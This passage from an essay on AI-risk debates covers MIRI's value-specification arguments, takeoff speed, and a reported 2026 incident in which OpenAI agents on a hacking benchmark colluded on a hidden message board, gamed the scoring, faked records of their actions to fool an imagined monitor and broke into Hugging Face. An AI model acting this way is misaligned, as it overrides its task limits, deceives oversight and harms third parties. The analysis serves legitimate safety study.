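2. People have a usable function that tells them how good any outcome is.
3. An AI tries to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 has adopted them as its own goals. He claims that when people ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good, its answers are nearly as reliable as an average person's, so engineers could soon use a model's answers in place of the utility function that nobody knew how to write. They could not do this with an AI that understood human values but lied about them or stayed silent.

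The usual reply, which Barnett attributes to Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger, is that he has misread the original claim. According to this reply, the hard part was always making an AI care about human values, so it does not matter how well GPT-4 can describe them. Soares has written that most of the problem is directing a powerful mind at anything at all, not choosing what to direct it at.

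Yudkowsky's 2006 reply to Hibbard already treated understanding the designers' intentions and pursuing them as separate problems. The 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda makes the same point with an example: people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to disapprove of contraceptives. So MIRI did not invent this distinction after language models appeared.

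But the same agenda also calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out what an AI's operators want in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this fairly realistic, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a man who tries to save his mother from a burning building by wishing her further from its centre, but does not specify that she must be alive. These texts are about getting the goal right, and Barnett is correct that MIRI presented this as a serious difficulty in its own right.

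However, MIRI's agenda also proposed a way to address this difficulty. No programmer can write a rule for recognising cats, but a program can learn to recognise them from examples, and the agenda suggests that machines should learn values in a similar way. Language models are a partial success for that proposal, but MIRI was wrong about the timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a reader's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, an AI able to explain human values would have arrived too late to help anyone design a safe one. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to use language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people in science.

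How much has been solved also depends on the standard. A model that judges as well as an average person today falls well short of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's standard in 2004. Barnett treats that standard as an ideal and notes that in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky asked only for an AI that would not kill everyone. By that lower standard, an ordinary person's judgement might be good enough.

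A model's grasp of human values might not be good enough if a powerful AI used it as a target. Suppose the model mistakenly gives its highest rating to one terrible plan in every 10,000. Someone who asks it about ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a mistake. An AI that searches a million plans for the highest rating will find about a hundred such mistakes. The agents in the 2017 experiments on human preferences exploited mistakes in their reward model in much the same way. Barnett's evidence comes from models that carry out fairly ordinary requests, and it is good evidence about that use.

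A year later Barnett restated his main point more simply. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected an AI to rigidly pursue a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, and that existing language models do not usually behave like that. Reviewers on LessWrong disagreed about the original article. One thought it was important but badly executed, and blamed its confrontational tone for the inconclusive discussion. Another thought that the whole community, not only MIRI, had changed its mind since 2007 about whether anyone could safely extract even a rough version of human values from a machine, and that people should say so.

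### Misaligned behaviour

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that knew they were exceeding their instructions and carried on.

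OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. By mistake, some exercises were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. Many agents with impossible exercises looked for a way to cheat through a shared store of software packages. There they noticed traces of other agents, and one agent set up a message board by creating folders in the store.

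About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any exercise. But they concluded from the paper describing the test that another AI would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

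So they spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. Some built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack. Others worked on faking records of their actions. A few agents coordinated the work, and one of them sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

The attack on Hugging Face began as part of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working login details for the site exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious data sets and became able to run their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined in. They were mainly looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked.

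Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought the research into cheating would be widely useful and because they tended to help their "peers". According to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent refused after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious.

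The incident strongly supports MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring. The agents could say what OpenAI wanted and that their own actions were wrong, but in most cases this did not stop them. The incident also fits Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence. Nobody had asked the agents to collect passwords, gain internet access or take over servers, but all of these looked useful for getting a passing score.

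Other details fit the early picture less well. An agent that cared only about its own score should not risk that score for others, yet some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercise. This may be partly because many of them thought they had already lost. An agent that had seen its flag by cheating called itself "poisoned", because it expected the imaginary check to disqualify it, and other agents used this to persuade it that it had nothing to lose. The agents also cooperated by messaging, ordering and pressuring one another rather than through proofs about each other's code, which is closer to what Christiano expected than to MIRI's mathematics.

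At least 96 of about 1,300 agents successfully faked part of the record of their actions, so the system displayed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, though better fakes would have been harder to find. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, they said they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. This is evidence of deliberate deception, but not of a plan to escape human control.

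It is much less clear whether the agents had lasting goals of their own. Training may have taught them to value high scores in every situation, or it may have taught them a narrower habit of passing tests by any available means, which would disappear on a different kind of task. Some may have joined mainly because hundreds of other agents were already doing so. All three explanations predict roughly the same behaviour in that week. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test the same models in other settings, but the investigators had no access to the internal OpenAI model that was mainly responsible.

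OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation, and the investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, which makes it less likely that the incident was a single strange accident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause.

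The investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI, which they admit was often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. A reader on LessWrong thought these terms were far too restrictive and wanted AI companies to accept investigators as independent as those who examine air crashes.

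In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning and possibly the last one. The attack supports Christiano's view that serious misbehaviour can appear while people can still study it. It gives less support to the hope that they will then correct it in time, since OpenAI's agents were using such boards two months before the attack.

### Speed

In the 2008 debate, Hanson asked Yudkowsky about growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded right only for the last stage, after an AI had developed nanotechnology. Before that, he expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, followed by an extremely fast improvement of two to six orders of magnitude.

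Christiano doubted that there was a threshold. He expected AI systems to improve AI by doing research much as people do, helping a little at first and gradually more. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He still thought AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, and that the world might become unrecognisable only months after AI began to have a large effect on it.

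Measurements so far show fast but fairly continuous progress. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The rate since 2024 amounts to about seventeenfold growth a year, compared with nearly fourfold for the rate since 2019, but nothing in the trend looks like a jump of several orders of magnitude in a week. METR later reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers its tasks too short to measure the best models reliably.

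In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Both companies were judging their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

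A share of 26% does not mean that research goes 26% faster, but a simple calculation gives a rough upper limit. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all and people do the rest as before. The whole then goes

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. With *s* = 0.26 this is about 1.35. It rises to 10 when AI does 90% of the work and to 100 when it does 99%. If AI's share grows steadily, most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end, when people are no longer holding up the rest.

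Gradual progress so far does not rule out a later jump. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes an argument that AI may improve predictably until it can do research by itself, then quickly go far beyond people. Yudkowsky's prediction that a small team would start this process without much computing power looks wrong, but his prediction of an intelligence explosion is still untested. Christiano's account fits the years since 2022 better, but those years do not include the stage he and Yudkowsky disagree about most.

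Garfinkel thought the early arguments for AI risk relied on a sudden takeoff as their central premise. A defender of those arguments replied that it hardly matters whether AI takes a week or four years to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman. That may be true of the danger itself, since people could lose control either way, but the difference matters a great deal for a research agenda. If the change took only a week, people would need a finished solution in advance, which MIRI's mathematicians were trying to provide. Over four years, researchers could study incidents like the one at Hugging Face and use AI systems to help them, provided they could tell whether the help was any good.
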